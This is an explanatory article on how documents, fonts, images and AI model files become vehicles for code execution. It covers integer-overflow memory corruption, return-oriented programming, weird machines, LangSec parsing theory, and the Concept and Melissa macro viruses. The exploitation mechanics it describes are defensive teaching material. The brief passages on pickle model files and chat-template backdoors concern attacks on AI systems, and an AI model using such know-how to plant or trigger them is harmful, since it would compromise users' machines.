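# How documents, fonts, images and AI model files became ways to attack computers

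## How opening a file can run an attacker's code

A malicious file is a document, picture, font, recording or other data file built to make a computer run an attacker's instructions when it is opened. Attackers have run code through Office documents, PDFs, fonts, pictures and audio, and more recently through the files that store AI models. Computer users were slower to distrust files of text, images or sound than programs from strangers, because a letter or a photograph seems to contain nothing that could run. Some of these attacks use a programming feature that the format's designers included on purpose, while others use a mistake in the software that reads the file.

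### Bytes and the programs that read them

A file is a row of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Nothing in the row marks some bytes as text and others as colours or instructions. Pomona College gives its computing students the example of the four bytes 00000000 00110101 00110000 00110001. A program that treats them as a whole number gets 3,485,745. Treated as a floating-point number, the usual way of storing fractions, they come to about 4.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Treated as text, on a machine that stores the lowest byte first, they spell "105". They could also be part of a picture or a memory address. The University of Western Australia's *CITS2002 Systems Programming* has a similar list, and adds that four bytes can be an instruction for the processor, which is the possibility that matters for security.

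Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains that, in the basic design, no hardware tag separates instructions from user input. If an attacker can get bytes into memory and direct the processor to them, the processor runs them.

The program that reads a file determines what its bytes do. An extension such as .jpg or .docx is only a hint about which program to start. Part of that program, called the parser, works out how the bytes are structured, such as which four give a picture's width, which four give its height, and where the colours begin. Other code then acts on the result. The attack surface is all the code that an attacker's input can reach, and it is often larger than the user would guess. Opening a single PDF can run a font interpreter and several image decoders.

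### Built-in execution and parser flaws

Built-in execution means that a file format is designed to let files carry instructions for the computer to run. A spreadsheet, for example, can contain a macro, a small program that an accounts clerk might use to gather the month's invoices into one table. A macro language that can open other workbooks and save files can usually also download a program and start it. A stranger's workbook can therefore attack the person who opens it without any error in the spreadsheet software, which runs the malicious macro the same way it runs the clerk's.

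A parser flaw is a programming error that lets a malformed file make the program reading it do something the format doesn't allow. Common photo formats, for example, store dimensions, colours and a few notes about the camera, and have no feature for running programs. But a decoder may use one number in the file to decide how much memory to reserve and another to decide how much to write. If the second number is larger, the decoder can overwrite memory that has nothing to do with the picture.

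A vendor can fix a parser flaw in an update without removing anything legitimate users want. Built-in execution is harder to remove because customers rely on it, so vendors are tempted to keep the feature, add a warning and leave the decision to whoever opens the file.

Attackers often find it easier to misuse a program's features than to exploit a memory error. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the "zero-days" of 2025, flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. Google's threat analysts tracked 90, of which about 35% were errors in handling memory. According to the review, other kinds often gave attackers reliable control without the complexity of a memory attack. One was unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored objects in a way that lets the stored bytes determine what code runs. The review also found that design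 flaws are harder for vendors to detect, because the software is "behaving as designed". Its count covers firewalls and operating systems as well as programs that open files, so the 35% is weak evidence about documents in particular.

A single format can also allow both routes. A built-in language needs an interpreter, which adds code that a file can reach, and that code can have parser flaws of its own.

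### A total that comes out as three

Computers usually store whole numbers using a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit number can hold any value from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1). Adding 1 to that maximum causes an integer overflow, in which the result wraps round to 0, much as an old car's mileage counter rolls over from all nines.

A file format might store its items in several sections, each beginning with a 32-bit count of its items. A program that reads this format adds up the counts, reserves memory for that many items, and copies the items in, one section after another. An attacker could write a file with three sections whose counts are 2,000,000,000, 2,000,000,000 and 294,967,299. Each count is a valid 32-bit number, but the total is 4,294,967,299, or 2³² + 3. The program keeps the total in 32 bits, so it loses the 2³² and stores 3.

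If each item takes 8 bytes, the program reserves 24 bytes. It then starts copying the first section, whose count is still two billion. The first three items fit, and the rest overwrite whatever the program stores after the reserved block. Writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, so that other data or control information changes, is called memory corruption. If the copying continued, it would soon reach addresses the program isn't allowed to access, and the operating system would stop the program. An attacker therefore needs the copying to end early, or the program to use some of the overwritten memory before the crash.

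The addition gives the right answer for ordinary files, so testing with them would never expose the mistake. Rejecting the file if the next count is larger than the room left below 2³², checked before each addition, would prevent it. Some theorists of input handling ask for much more. They want programs to use a recogniser, which is code that accepts exactly the valid inputs and rejects everything else before the rest of the program uses it.

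The pattern is common enough to have its own entry, *CWE-680*, in a public catalogue of software weaknesses from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The entry describes a calculation that wraps, causing the program to reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. MITRE's example is image-processing code that multiplies the number of images by the 10 kilobytes each one needs. If 10 kilobytes is taken as 10,000 bytes and the size is a 32-bit number, 429,497 images need 4,294,970,000 bytes, but the program would reserve only 2,704, too little for even one image. MITRE rates the weakness as often prevalent in C and C++, which leave the programmer to check that a write stays inside its block of memory. Much of the software that decodes documents and media is written in these languages.

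### From a stray write to control of the program

An attacker can sometimes do more than crash a program and take control of it, because programs store numbers among their data that determine which code runs next. When one routine calls another, the processor saves a return address, which is where it should resume afterwards, close to the called routine's working data. A write that runs past the end of that data can replace the return address, and the processor then continues from the new address. In the example of the miscounted items, the data next to the overrun memory is more likely to be other objects that the program has created. Some of those objects hold the addresses of routines that the program will call the next time it draws or deletes them.

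Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2013 survey whose short title stands for "systematization of knowledge", set out what is still the standard account of such an attack. It has six steps:

1. A pointer, meaning a stored memory address, goes outside the block it belongs to.
2. The program writes through that pointer.
3. The write changes a code pointer, such as a return address.
4. The new value is the address of code that the attacker wants to run.
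5. The program uses the changed value in a call or a return.
6. The processor runs the attacker's choice.

Defenders can try to break the sequence at any point. But the sequence can also loop, because a bad write may change a pointer, and the program's next use of that pointer is a new memory error. One small mistake can thus grow into the ability to read and write memory wherever the attacker likes. Theorists call the result a weird machine, meaning an unintended computer that the attacker can program.

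An attacker may not need to redirect a program's execution. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable named isAdmin, which starts out false. The program checks it before allowing privileged operations, so if an attacker overwrites it with true, the program's own correct code allows them. The review *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts memory attacks into those that hijack the order of execution, those that alter other data, and those that leak information.

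### What the defences changed

Non-executable memory, one of two defences now standard on ordinary computers, lets the operating system mark regions of memory that hold data, so that the processor refuses to run anything in them, such as machine instructions hidden in a picture's colour values. Attackers responded by making the program's own code run in an order its programmers never intended. In return-oriented programming, the attacker writes a list of addresses into memory. Each address leads to a few useful instructions at the end of one of the program's routines, and the return instruction that follows them sends the processor to the next address in the list.

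Such a list works only if the attacker knows the addresses. Address randomisation places the program, its libraries and its data at different addresses each time, so a list prepared in advance points to the wrong places. But each library moves as one block and the distances inside it stay the same, so a single leaked address reveals all the others in that block, as Portland State University points out. After the leak, the attack still has to calculate those addresses on the victim's machine. If the document format has a scripting language, a script can do the arithmetic. Some image attacks have also managed it, although a plain image seems to offer no way to do so.

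Both defences leave the original error in place but make it harder to exploit. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues judged that the deployed protections made exploitation "much harder" but that attackers could still get round them. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding serious flaws, built an attack on an Android phone and spent three weeks on the exploit for its kernel, the core of the operating system. Address randomisation in the kernel was not working on that phone. The team estimated that it would have added about six weeks, perhaps enough to make them drop the attempt. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of the contest between attackers and defenders, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call it "far from resolved". They note that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not, alone, stop attackers from reusing it.

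A more thorough remedy is to write parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust. The total in the example might still wrap round to three, but the program would stop when it tried to write a fourth item, rather than overwrite neighbouring memory. However, a lot of older C and C++ code is still in use.

A sandbox limits the damage after an attacker has taken over a program. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as a restricted environment that prevents software from using any system resource it isn't authorised to use. A phone maker might run its audio decoder in a process that cannot open the owner's files or reach the network. An attacker who takes over the decoder then gains little access and needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. A series of flaws used this way is called an exploit chain.

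Chains matter most in zero-click attacks, which work without any action by the victim. CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025) explains that the flaw triggers while the phone processes an incoming message or call, before anything appears on the screen. Phones automatically open files to make previews or transcribe voice messages, and each such feature exposes more parsers to files from strangers. Advice not to open unexpected attachments doesn't help against these attacks. Parser flaws suit them particularly well, since a user usually has to allow a macro to run.

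### Recorded flaws and real attacks

Publicly disclosed flaws are usually cited by CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number, which consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-27940. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines it as an identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The programme began in 1999, and MITRE runs it with US government money, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*.

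A CVE number records that a flaw exists, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. "Exploited in the wild" is a stronger claim. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires reliable evidence that someone ran, or tried to run, malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Attempts against a decoy machine count, but scanning for vulnerable systems and researchers' demonstrations do not.

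Far more vulnerabilities are reported than attackers are known to use. RIA, Estonia's information system authority, puts the number reported in 2025 at more than 48,000, about 20% above 2024, in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*. According to an older figure in CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from data going back to 2019, attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief reported that researchers forecasting another record in 2026 attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, including AI-assisted discovery, so a rising count doesn't show that software is getting worse. Counts of exploitation, meanwhile, leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

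### Model files and inference engines

An AI language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A model file stores the weights, usually with metadata such as settings and the names and dimensions of the tables that hold the weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. An inference engine is the software that loads the file and runs the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) ran the same models on four widely used engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang.

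The engine only multiplies and adds the weights, which makes them look as inert as the colours in a photograph, but it has to parse the file first. It reads how many tables there are, multiplies their dimensions to get their sizes, reserves memory and copies the numbers in. This is the same procedure that went wrong in the three sections above. Eight billion is more than a 32-bit number can hold, so engines need 64-bit numbers for such totals, and these also wrap round, at 2⁶⁴, if a file gives absurd dimensions. Many engines also hand the work to graphics processors, which, according to Jacobs and colleagues, still lack basic memory protections that programmers have taken for granted on ordinary processors for two decades.

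Some AI model files also contain instructions that software is designed to run. Pickle, a Python format that many people have used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and some model files include a small program that formats the conversation for the model.

The flaws recorded so far are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories connected with language-model software, a category that covers more than model loading, and found no implementation weakness unique to language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) cites an integer overflow in the code llama.cpp uses to read model files, which bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw.

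## Language-theoretic security and weird machines

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats every input format as a formal language, a precisely defined set of valid strings. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to develop its foundations in 2009. Its supporters argue that input-handling flaws keep recurring because programmers rarely define which inputs are valid and rarely check an input in full before using it. LangSec mostly aims to keep bad input out. The theory of weird machines, which developed alongside it, describes how an attacker can program the software once bad input gets in.

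### Exploits as programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers came to see their work as a kind of programming. The stack overflow attacks of the 1990s usually delivered the attacker's own machine instructions, but the target program's own code copied them into memory in a loop and jumped to them when a function returned. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that attackers didn't need to supply instructions, because a suitable block of data could make the program's standard library do the same job. By 2000 others were chaining together several pieces of existing code, an early form of return-oriented programming.

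One of the less obvious pieces an attacker can borrow is the memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to the rest of a program. It may keep its free blocks in a linked list, in which each block stores the addresses of its neighbours. An overflow can replace those addresses. When the program later releases the damaged block, the allocator updates the list as usual and writes a value the attacker chose to a location the attacker chose. Bratus and colleagues call this a "weird instruction", because it moves data as an ordinary processor instruction would. All the weird instructions available in a program make up its weird machine, and the malicious input is the program that runs on that machine. The term "weird machine" goes back to a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a page at Dartmouth College.

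On this view, a working exploit is a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation its designers thought impossible. Bratus and colleagues recall a hoax from when email was plain text. It warned of a message that would harm anyone who read it. Experts laughed because text could not take over a mail program. Within a few years, mail programs were displaying messages that contained active code, and "don't open email from strangers" had become serious advice.

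LangSec (2026), the call for papers for the field's annual workshop, states the idea in its most general form: any software that processes inputs is an interpreter, and the inputs are its programs. An image decoder, for example, chooses its next step according to the bytes it reads. In a correct decoder, those choices can lead only to a picture or an error message. How much more a file can make a faulty decoder do depends on the decoder's code and cannot be determined from the format's specification.

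### Where file formats fall in the Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked formal languages by how much their grammars can express. Each class in this ranking, now called the Chomsky hierarchy, has a matching type of abstract machine that can recognise its languages, and the machines differ mainly in their memory.

A parser for a regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. Web addresses are regular, and so are network packets of fixed length. JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, is not regular because it allows lists inside lists to any depth. Its parser has to remember every bracket that is still open, so it needs a stack, a memory in which only the newest item can be read. Languages that can be parsed with a stack are called context-free.

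Many binary formats contain a length field, a number that gives the size of what follows. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a paper by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith from the 2026 LangSec workshop, uses a toy format in which "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can describe this format, because the number determines how many letters must follow it. Length fields take a format up to the context-sensitive languages, which a machine can recognize using memory proportional to the length of the input. Other formats use offsets, numbers that give the position of something elsewhere in the file. A PDF has a table of the positions where its objects begin, so a program reading the file has to jump around instead of working from start to finish. The languages at the top of the hierarchy need a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory.

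Lucas and colleagues sorted common formats into these classes and several newer ones. The table gives the weakest Chomsky class they found sufficient for each format.

| Format | Weakest sufficient class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web address (URI) | Regular | A (very long) regular expression matches it |
| JSON | Context-free | Lists and dictionaries nest to any depth |
| PNG image | Context-sensitive | Length fields divide the data into blocks |
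| ELF, the program format of Unix-like systems | Context-sensitive | The header locates tables by offset |
| ZIP archive | Turing machine; context-sensitive is an open question | Repeated sizes, backward references, compressed streams |
| PDF | Turing machine | Offsets, plus embedded fonts, images and scripts |

These placements idealise the formats slightly. As Lucas and colleagues point out, most practical formats are technically finite, because a 32-bit length field can specify only a limited number of bytes. In principle a parser could look each file up in a list of all the valid ones, but the list would have more entries than the universe has atoms. The hierarchy therefore helps show what kind of reasoning a sensible parser needs, but it is a poor guide to what a finite machine could do in theory.

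### Questions that no program can always answer

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Undecidability matters for any format that can contain a general-purpose program. Lucas and colleagues illustrate this with PDFs that contain JavaScript. A checker can confirm that the script obeys JavaScript's grammar, but if validity also required the script to run without error, no checker could always tell whether a PDF was valid.

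*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a founding 2011 text by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, is less careful about this difference. It says that the database language SQL became hopeless to validate when it gained a feature that made it Turing-complete, meaning able to express any computation. But compilers routinely check the grammar of Turing-complete languages. No method can decide in general what a program in such a language will do when it runs, so the paper is right about predicting the harm a query might cause but wrong about checking the query's grammar.

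LangSec relies even more on another undecidable question, whether two grammars describe the same set of inputs. An algorithm can always settle this for regular languages and for deterministic context-free languages, which a parser with a stack can read without guessing which rule applies. No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars in general or for more powerful classes. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, put the boundary of decidability slightly too high by treating every unambiguous grammar as deterministic. Palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a parser reading one from left to right must guess where the middle is.

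The result matters because modern systems often contain several parsers for the same format, written by different people. If the format is rich enough, no tool can take any two of them and always determine correctly whether they accept the same files, though a proof about one particular pair may still be possible. Lucas and colleagues also note a surprising exception. For context-free grammars, the stricter question of whether two grammars also give every input the same structure is decidable.

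### Parser differentials and shotgun parsing

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith observe that each program may look free of bugs on its own, which makes the fault hard to find.

The best-known early cases involve the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson examined how different programs read certificates that contained several site names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer also accepted others further along, and Firefox accepted them all. An attacker could put a harmless site's name first and a bank's second, and get a certificate from an authority that had noticed only the harmless one. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, counts more than 20 differences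 in how programs read certificates in the 2009 work.

In the Android "Master Key" flaws, one parser, written in Java, checked a package's signature, while another, written in C++, installed the package. Android packages are ZIP archives, and the two parsers disagreed about what certain archives contained, so an attacker could get Android to verify one set of files and install another. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs. Any security scanner, including one that inspects pickle files, is open to the same problem, because its results are reliable only if it reads the file the way the target program will.

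A related weakness is shotgun parsing, in which a program's input checks are scattered through the code that processes the input. Bratus and Patterson (2012), in *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, called it the deadliest pattern. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input, and its state is hard to predict. Reviewers also can't identify a line after which all the data is known to be valid. Momot and colleagues cite the web server nginx, whose hand-written parser spread 272 single-character cases over 57 branching statements. Security researchers took more than ten years to find an integer overflow in it, even though it was very similar to one they had thoroughly understood in the Apache server in 2002.

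### Dullien's model of exploitation

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gave a precise definition of "weird machine", which had been a loose term for years. The model starts from the machine the programmer wanted, which Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine. It has a finite number of states, each input moves it from one state to another, and by definition it has no bugs.

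Dullien's example is a small machine for keeping secrets. Each input is a pair of 32-bit numbers, a password *p* and a secret *s*. If the password is new and the machine holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair. If the password matches a stored one, it prints the stored secret and deletes that pair. In any other case, including when either number is zero, it prints 0. The machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs.

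The specification also needs a security property to define what counts as a successful attack. Here the property is that an attacker who doesn't know a password can do no better than guess, so the probability of having obtained somebody else's secret after *n* messages must be at most *n*/2³².

Nobody sells a processor that is this machine, so the programmer writes a program that emulates it on an ordinary one. Each state of the real processor, including all its memory and the line it will run next, then belongs to one of three groups:

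- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, and always leads to a sane state before the program prints anything, whatever input arrives.
- A weird state is anything else.

A processor can enter a weird state because of a programming error, a hardware fault that flips a bit, or damage to the program's stored code. The program usually can't detect this. It keeps running steps that the programmer wrote for sane states, and each step usually turns one weird state into another.

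From then on, the attacker's input works as a list of instructions. A programmer thinks of the code as the program and the input as data. The attacker controls only the input, so for the attacker the input is the program and the memory is the data. Dullien points out that the two views are mathematically equivalent. The difference is harmless as long as every reachable state is sane, because the input can then trigger only what the designer allowed. From a weird state, the same inputs can reach states that nobody has mapped. The resulting computing device is the weird machine, which is awkward to use because the attacker has to study it to learn what each instruction does.

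In this model, an attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state (setup), pushes it into a weird state (instantiation), and then sends inputs that break a security property (programming). An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property, so a crash is not an exploit unless the specification required the program to stay up. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) also objects to the habit of showing how dangerous an attack is by proving it Turing-complete, since a machine may be able to compute anything and still have no way to break a security property.

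### An exploitable program and an unexploitable one

Dullien wrote the secret-keeping machine in two ways and assumed the same attacker for both. The attacker can pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory, once, anywhere except in the processor's few registers. Most real attackers cannot choose the time and place of a bit flip so freely, so surviving this attacker is strong evidence that a program is robust against single-bit errors.

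One version keeps its pairs in linked lists. Each record takes up three memory cells, holding the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs so that one of the attacker's own records lies just before the victim's in memory, with another of the attacker's records pointing to it.
2. The attacker flips one bit, which adds 1 to that pointer. The program now starts reading the record one cell too late. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, the address after it for a secret, and the victim's password, in the next cell, for the address of another record.
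3. The attacker sends the number that the program now takes for a password. The program finds a match, prints the supposed secret and releases the record. To release it, the program writes the address of the first free record, 12 in Dullien's diagram, into the record's third cell. That cell holds the victim's password.
4. The victim's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

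The program's code always ran in an order its author intended, so a defence that protects only return addresses and other code pointers would not have stopped the attacker.

The other version keeps its pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots, which the program searches from the beginning each time. To show that this version is safe, Dullien lists everything one flipped bit can do and proves that an attacker without the flip could have done nearly as well. Flipping a bit in a pair the attacker knows gains nothing, because the attacker could have retrieved the pair and stored the altered version. Flipping a bit in an unknown password just produces another unknown password. A few flips lead to weird states, such as two slots with the same password, but ordinary messages soon return the program to a sane state, and it prints nothing the attacker could not have obtained without the flip. To imitate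 a flip in a particular slot, the attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and then empty them, so Dullien allows for 10,000 extra messages. The flip therefore helps the attacker at most as much as 10,000 extra guesses would, which give about one chance in 430,000 of getting the secret.

The key difference seems to be that the linked-list version stores addresses among its data. One wrong bit in an address makes the program treat unrelated cells as a record, and its next write goes to the wrong place. In the array version, a flipped bit can corrupt only a value, because the program computes each position in a register. The proof therefore depends on the attacker being unable to alter the registers. Dullien leaves open whether stored addresses are the general explanation, and which other data structures could be made equally robust without slowing the program too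 much.

The proof shows that an unexploitable program is possible, and the linked-list attack shows how little complexity an attacker needs. The proof doesn't show that any real image decoder is safe, because the array program is only 45 lines long and its attacker changes one bit, whereas an overflow in a real decoder may change thousands of bytes next to many stored addresses. Dullien concludes that checks that detect corrupted memory and stop the program are more worthwhile than blocking a single exploit technique, which attackers may have to work around only once before reusing the workaround against the same target.

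### What LangSec prescribes

LangSec advises designers to choose the simplest language that can do the job. Sassaman and colleagues describe computing power as a privilege that should be given to strangers as sparingly as access to files. If a format doesn't need nesting, it should not allow it, and a parser should be no more powerful than its format requires. Momot and colleagues set the upper limit at the deterministic context-free languages, the largest of the standard classes for which a tool can check whether any two grammars define the same language. CBCL, a language for messages between AI agents that Hugo O'Connor presented at the 2026 workshop, stays within this limit even when agents define new vocabulary for each other.

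Binary formats are hard to keep within the limit. Momot and colleagues say that Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, can stay within it if designers avoid complicated internal dependencies. Lucas and colleagues, however, place Protocol Buffers outside the context-free languages, and classify PNG, ZIP, ELF and PDF as exceeding the limit too. Researchers have since defined classes of languages that fit real formats better, including the "calc-regular" languages of 2017, which handle length fields and can still be parsed in time proportional to the file's size.

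Another LangSec rule is full recognition before processing, which means that a recogniser checks the whole input against the grammar before the rest of the program begins. In the example of the file with three sections and a total of 2³² + 3 items, an attacker would normally send a short file that declares all those items without containing them, and the recogniser would reject it because it ends too early. But a file of about 34 gigabytes that really contained all the items would pass, and the program's total would still wrap round to three. The grammar therefore has to include every limit that the later code depends on, in this case a maximum for the total.

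Programs that exchange data should also share one grammar, and preferably generate their parsers from it. This contradicts Jon Postel's famous principle from the early internet that software should be liberal in what it accepts. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) blames misreadings of the principle for much of the internet's insecurity. If programs tolerate malformed input in different ways, they end up interpreting the same message differently.

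The best figures on whether LangSec would help come from Momot and colleagues, who reviewed the 47 security flaws recorded in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016 and judged that following LangSec would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected or had already found invalid. They put none in the category for overly complex languages. These are LangSec advocates' judgements about what would have happened, and they cover only one library. They provide good evidence for checking input fully in one place, but much weaker evidence for the limit based on the Chomsky hierarchy.

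### Objections and replies

A practical objection is that nobody can redesign formats already in use. People will go on opening PDFs and Office documents, whatever class of language they belong to. LangSec researchers usually propose filtering old formats down to a safe subset. Felix Lindner's Blitzableiter did this for Flash, a web animation format that attackers exploited constantly. It checked each file strictly before the Flash player received it. The drawbacks of filtering are that some legitimate files use the forbidden features and that the filter itself has to parse the difficult format.

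Another answer is to keep the format and replace the parser. EverParse generates parsers with a mathematical proof of correctness, but somebody must first write a precise specification of the format. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (2025), a talk at the LangSec workshop, presented a system that uses AI and automated testing to draft specifications from existing code and documents. This could remove much of the labour that has kept verified parsers rare. However, a specification drawn from old code may preserve its mistakes, a problem Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg raised at the following year's workshop. Speed is another obstacle. According to the workshop's 2026 abstracts, Peter Brady and Sean Smith found that the overhead of validating data at every function boundary puts developers off, and they proposed repeating a check only where the data has changed.

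A more fundamental problem is that valid input can do harm. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) distinguishes flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it, where a program passes untrusted text to a powerful service that carries out the instructions in it. Poll puts malicious macros in Office documents among the forwarding flaws because they are another way to send commands to the operating system. Even a perfect recogniser would accept a document containing one. Poll adds that most LangSec research has concentrated on parser bugs and that its list of errors omits many causes of forwarding flaws.

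LangSec does address this problem, because its advice to limit computing power applies to what an input can request as well as to its grammar. Its supporters would question whether a document format should have macros at all. Where a service must stay powerful, Poll recommends restricting how input reaches it. A web shop can write its database query in advance, with a placeholder for the customer's name, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Programmers can also give trusted and untrusted text different types, which lets the compiler catch places where the two mix. These remedies fit LangSec's principles, but they require someone to decide what strangers may ask for, which a grammar cannot determine.

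Many flaws lie outside parsing. The 12 OpenSSL flaws that Momot and colleagues considered beyond LangSec's reach mostly involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous tasks. Researchers have also built weird machines from the features that make modern processors fast, without a malformed file. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary on that work in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, treats the programmer's initial error as only one of many ways to reach the same unintended machine. If that is right, attackers could still reach it when the parser is secure.

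Sassaman and colleagues concede that a correct parser cannot make a system unexploitable, but claim that it greatly reduces the attack surface. This claim holds up well for software that opens files from strangers, since the file is often the attacker's only way in. Some researchers are extending LangSec beyond files. At the 2026 workshop, Imani Palmer, Edmond Rogers and Rob Adams treated the sequence of calls a program makes to a low-level interface as a language, and looked for sequences that the interface accepts but should not.

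## Office documents and macros

The simplest macros in Microsoft Office replay keystrokes, but by the mid-1990s Word had a complete programming language, WordBasic. Microsoft later gave the main Office programs a more powerful one, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). The Independent's *Following the wrong script* links VBA's appeal to "work-flow automation", in which documents do part of a firm's routine work. A macro in a sales workbook might total the week's orders, write a report in Word and email it to the managers.

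Word also ran some macros automatically. *Document Macro Viruses*, an early demonstration paper by Joel McNamara, lists five reserved names for such macros, including AutoOpen, which runs when a document opens, and AutoClose, which runs when it closes. The paper was itself a Word document containing a sample AutoClose macro. Macros in Word's default template, NORMAL.DOT, are available in every document. If a macro runs when a document opens and copies itself into this template, it stays on the computer after the document closes and can copy itself into whatever the user works on next.

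### Concept

Researchers had described macro viruses for the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet years before anyone released one for Word. In the summer of 1995, Concept became the first macro virus to spread widely. Sarah Gordon analysed it in Virus Bulletin (1995) and thought its techniques were so simple that "any idiot" could reuse them.

When someone opened an infected document, Word ran its AutoOpen macro. This macro first checked for a macro named PayLoad, a sign that the computer already had the virus, and for one named FileSaveAs, a name the virus had to use. If it found neither, it copied four macros into NORMAL.DOT and displayed a box containing only the number 1. One of the four took over Word's "Save As" command, so every document the user then saved with it received a copy of the virus, including an AutoOpen macro that would run on the next reader's computer.

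Concept's PayLoad macro contained only a comment, "That's enough to prove my point", and did nothing, though Gordon noted that a trivial change would have made it do damage. Concept infected both Macintosh and Windows computers because it consisted of Word macros rather than processor instructions. Antivirus programs didn't usually scan Word documents. Gordon also pointed out that people whose mail software opened messages in Word could now catch a virus by reading email, despite the standard reassurance that nobody could.

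Microsoft helped spread the Concept virus by sending it to hardware makers on a CD-ROM for testing Windows 95. *MS-Word Macro Viruses* puts the number of recipients in the hundreds. Digital Equipment Corporation gave infected disks to delegates at a conference in Dublin that September, according to a later issue of Virus Bulletin. Microsoft said that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called for help reported the virus, but that figure doesn't show how many had it without noticing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, Microsoft product manager Michael Hebert called it "a wake-up call" because the same thing could happen to many other applications.

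Microsoft's first remedy was another set of macros, installed in the same template as the virus. Whenever a document contained macros, these macros asked the user whether to open it anyway, remove its macros or cancel. For most of the next 27 years, Office defended against malicious macros mainly by asking users some version of that question.

### Melissa

By 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants of macro viruses for Word and other products. Word 97 had a checkbox that turned on a warning about macros. Word 2000 had three security levels: "High" silently ignored macros unless they carried a signature from a source the user trusted, "Medium" prompted the user to choose whether to run them, and "Low" ran all macros.

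On Friday 26 March 1999, CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began to receive reports of a new virus called Melissa. It arrived as a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, with the subject "Important Message From" followed by the sender's name. CERT/CC (1999) knew of no new vulnerability exploited by the virus. If the recipient opened the document with macros enabled, Melissa lowered Word's security setting so that later macros would run without a warning. It then used Outlook to mail itself to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read. It also infected Word's default template, NORMAL.DOT, so new documents on that computer carried the virus too, and Melissa could mail a confidential report to 50 of the user's contacts.

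An address book entry could also stand for a group. Virus Bulletin (1999) noted that the address books companies kept on shared servers seemed to contain many group addresses. If ten of the 50 entries were lists of 100 people each, opening one document would reach 1,040 people.

By Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT/CC (1999) had first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations, one of which received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes. Some organisations shut down their mail systems. A Microsoft spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the company was affected and had limited its email.

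### Why the warnings failed

Microsoft tightened the defaults after Melissa. Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* says Microsoft has disabled macros by default since Office 2003, but that many users still fell for well-made tricks. In later versions, a document from the internet opened with a warning bar and an "Enable Content" button, and one click ran the macros. Office then treated the file as trusted and did not show the warning for it again.

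The attacker wrote everything below Office's warning bar. Attackers usually tried to persuade the recipient that the document was important and could not be read without enabling macros. A common lure was a picture styled like a Microsoft notice, which claimed that the file was protected and explained which button to click. Office's own warning was vague by comparison. Office could not make it more specific by working out what a macro was for, because no program can do this for every macro. The same limit applies to pickle files that contain AI models.

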